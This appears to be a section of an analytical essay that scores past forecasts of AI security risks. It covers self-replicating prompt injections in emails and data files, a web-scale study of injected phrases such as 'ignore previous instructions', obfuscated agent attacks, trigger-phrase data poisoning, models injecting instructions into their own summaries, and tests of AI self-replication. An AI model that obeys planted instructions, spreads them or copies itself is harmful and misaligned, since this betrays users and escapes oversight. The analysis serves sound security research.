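The most alarming item on the 2023 list was a prompt that spreads like a computer worm. In the mock version, an email told an assistant to forward the message to everyone in the user's address book, so that other assistants would read it. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a more developed version and used it against test email assistants.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that, while attacking its own models in training, it had found prompts that get a model to copy them into its output. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest example. A user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training session at the gym. The email contains hidden instructions to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system can index it. The assistant complies, so its reply carries the same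 instructions to the next reader. In another example, a fake system warning in a data file got the model to delete its report and copy the attack into a new file.

These attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which were no longer OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI had seen no sign of such prompts in real incidents, and Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the company observed no effects outside simulated tools. Three and a half years after the forecast, the mechanism clearly works, but no known outbreak has occurred. It is too early to call the forecast a success or a failure.

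### What people actually put on web pages

Evidence for other items on the list comes from outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and used two other search services to find more. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections. Those in the main sample were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

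Some injections had more than one purpose, so the categories overlap:

| Purpose | Injections | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, usually by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | Yes |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material from AI systems | 4,093 | No |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | No |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | Yes |
| Stealing data | 13 | Yes |

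Greshake and colleagues correctly predicted both disruption and hidden advertising, which they compared to the tricks websites use to rank higher in search results. Their forecast was poor at identifying who would use these techniques. They wrote about attackers, but nearly four-fifths of these injections were in content from the websites' own operators, many of whom apparently wanted to keep AI systems away.

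The 2023 list also included fraud and links to malware. One website had 1,262 injections telling AI systems to send the user to another site, but it is unclear whether the second site was fraudulent.

The 13 cases are weak evidence that data theft is a negligible risk. The search covered public pages, and a thief would be more likely to email a particular company. It also looked for well-known phrases, which were left out of the EchoLeak email because a filter would have caught them. Searching for those phrases may also explain why 99% of the injections were blunt orders to drop the current task. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models followed such orders at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they received the page with its structure intact.

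The forecasters were also right that attackers would find ways to disguise their instructions. They had got Bing Chat to follow an encoded prompt. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports six attacks on real systems, including an obfuscated command to a Claude agent that operates a computer. In another case, the instructions were inside an add-on that the user had accepted as trustworthy.

The 2023 paper raised the possibility that agents which reflect on their own output might inject instructions into themselves. Willison reports that in 2026 OpenAI caught models in training doing this in the summaries they write for themselves when they run short of context. The prediction deserves some credit, but it was only one suggestion in a list of topics for future research, and nobody seems to have planned for it.

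### Whether anyone acted on the 2023 forecasts

Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft about the vulnerability before publishing. They found it hard to imagine a foolproof defense, and OpenAI said much the same in December 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that invents attacks, and then trained its main models to resist those attacks. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that type. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override the model's rules, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. Both rates are for attacks that OpenAI generated, not for real use.

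Unlike camera makers, AI companies responded to the warning by improving their defenses. But they still connected their AI systems to other systems, which let the forecast come true.

### The 2019 workshop

The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes a panel on how people might attack systems that use AI. The speakers mostly had in mind programs that sort things into categories, such as pictures of road signs. They described several attacks, some of which researchers had already shown to work:

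- **Altering an input.** Small changes can make a program misread a picture or pass a malicious file as safe. In July 2019, researchers got malware past the AI-based antivirus program Cylance by adding text from a video game to it.
- **Altering road signs.** One speaker showed a stop sign with stickers that a program read as a speed limit. In 2020, researchers at McAfee used a strip of tape to make an older Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85. There is no well-documented crash from such an attack.
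- **Poisoning training data.** In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase.
- **Extracting training data or the model itself.** In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal passages of its training data by asking it to repeat a word forever. In 2025, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models' output to train a competitor.
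- **Causing false alarms.** An audience member suggested flooding a detection system with fake attacks to exhaust the people who check its warnings. It is unclear whether anyone has done this to an AI system on a large scale.

One speaker also estimated that perhaps 90% of general defenses would fail against attackers who adapted to them. Later experience with prompt injection fits this estimate well.

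The panel did well on the attacks it considered, but it missed indirect prompt injection, which became the main security problem for AI agents within about five years. This was hardly the speakers' fault. They could extrapolate from existing systems, but the new risk came from programs that read emails from strangers and act on them, and nobody was selling those yet.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested in an early commentary that hackers might one day automate the search for vulnerabilities, the choice of targets and the attack itself, but stressed that this had not yet happened. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. CSET was right about the kind of attack but gave no date, and the campaign was more an example of people misusing AI than of AI systems creating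 risks by interacting with other systems.

### Incidents and company disclosures

All these cases start with a forecast that somebody remembered. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) instead started with incidents and checked whether the companies involved had warned of that type of risk. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

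| Had the company disclosed this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies had disclosed 62% of system failures beforehand, compared with about 1% of harms to society such as disinformation. System failures include security vulnerabilities and false information. The share of system failures that the companies never disclosed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26.

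This doesn't necessarily mean that companies became better forecasters. A company that lists every type of risk will never miss one, and Allmendinger and colleagues didn't count the disclosed risks that never led to an incident. As a check, they shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. After shuffling, 54% of system failures still matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 62% in the real data, so the disclosures did only slightly better than chance.

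Many of the matches also depended on a filing's broad statement about the company's AI as a whole, so a company could get credit without knowing which product would fail. But a company that didn't disclose a risk may still have foreseen it and judged that investors wouldn't care. The results therefore only roughly measure which risks companies chose to mention, and they exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately owned.

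### The scores

| Forecast | Time until the outcome | What had happened by late 2026 | Did people act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms that spread in minutes (2002) | 5 months | Slammer did, by a simpler method | No |
| Remote control of cars (2011) | 4 years | Researchers took over a Jeep | Slowly |
| Hijacked devices with factory passwords (2010) | 6 years | Mirai took over about 600,000 | No |
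| "Cyber Pearl Harbor" (1991 and 2012) | No date given | Serious attacks, but nothing on that scale | Governments spent heavily |
| Phone virus epidemic (2009) | No date given | No general epidemic | Yes, through better phone design |
| Data theft by prompt injection (2023) | Months to 2 years | Researchers did it in real products | Partly |
| Persistence and remote control (2023) | 1.5 to 3 years | Researchers did it in real software | Mostly afterwards |
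| Self-spreading prompts (2023) | Still open | Worked in tests, with no known outbreak | Yes, some training against them |
| Disruption and hidden promotion (2023) | Under 3 years | In real use, often by website owners | Partly |
| Fraud and malware links (2023) | Unclear | Some redirection of users, purpose unknown | Partly |
| Altered inputs and road signs (2019) | Months to 1 year | Researchers fooled real products | Partly |
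| Poisoned data and extraction (2019) | 4 to 6 years | Mostly demonstrations | Partly |
| False-alarm attacks (2019) | Unclear | No clear case | Unclear |
| Risks in company filings (2016–26) | Varied | 45% of incidents matched an earlier disclosure | Unclear |

Of the five things one might anticipate, forecasters were best at predicting the kind of failure. Most of the specific warnings here described something that later worked, at least in a demonstration.

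Forecasters sometimes also identified where an attack could happen, if the system already existed. Checkoway's team named the connections through which someone could break into a car's systems, and Cui and Stolfo could have listed the vulnerable devices by address. But nobody predicted that a worm would reach a nuclear plant through a contractor's line, or that a Teams feature would carry data out of Copilot. Forecasters often knew which product was exposed but not which of its connections an attack would use.

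These forecasts were poor on timing. Almost none included a date, and the predicted events came a few months to six years later. Staniford and his colleagues predicted how fast a worm would spread once it started, which is useful to someone designing a defense, but they didn't predict when one would start.

None of the main forecasts gave a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Omitting probabilities may have been sensible, but it means this record can't show whether people could accurately estimate the probabilities of interaction risks.

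Forecasts of damage had a mixed record. The 2010 count of vulnerable devices was a good guide to the size of the Mirai botnet, but warnings of a Pearl Harbor-style cyberattack greatly overstated what would happen. Most of the other forecasters didn't estimate damage.

### How the choice of cases limits the conclusion

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the 2010 scan because of Mirai, and the 2011 car research because of the Jeep. Suppose security researchers publish 500 warnings in a year, and five are followed by a famous attack within a given period. Someone who starts with those attacks will find that all five had a warning, even though only 1% of the warnings were followed by a famous attack. A company deciding which warnings to act on needs the 1% figure, but most of the evidence here resembles what someone would find by starting with the attacks.

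The two lists from 2019 and 2023 are less vulnerable to this problem, because each includes predictions that failed or are still open. Even so, both became well known partly because AI security became important. A fairer test would be to take every attack paper from one conference and check them ten years later.

More forecasts that are easy to check would also help. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, made one in October. They tested whether an AI model could copy itself onto another device and run there without human help. Larger models could already do this in simplified tests. Small models, which could run on cheap devices such as Android TV boxes, managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models will be able to copy themselves this way by the end of 2026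 if they keep improving at their past rate. In January, anyone with the same tests will be able to check this prediction, though the tests don't measure whether a small model will ever spread through people's homes.
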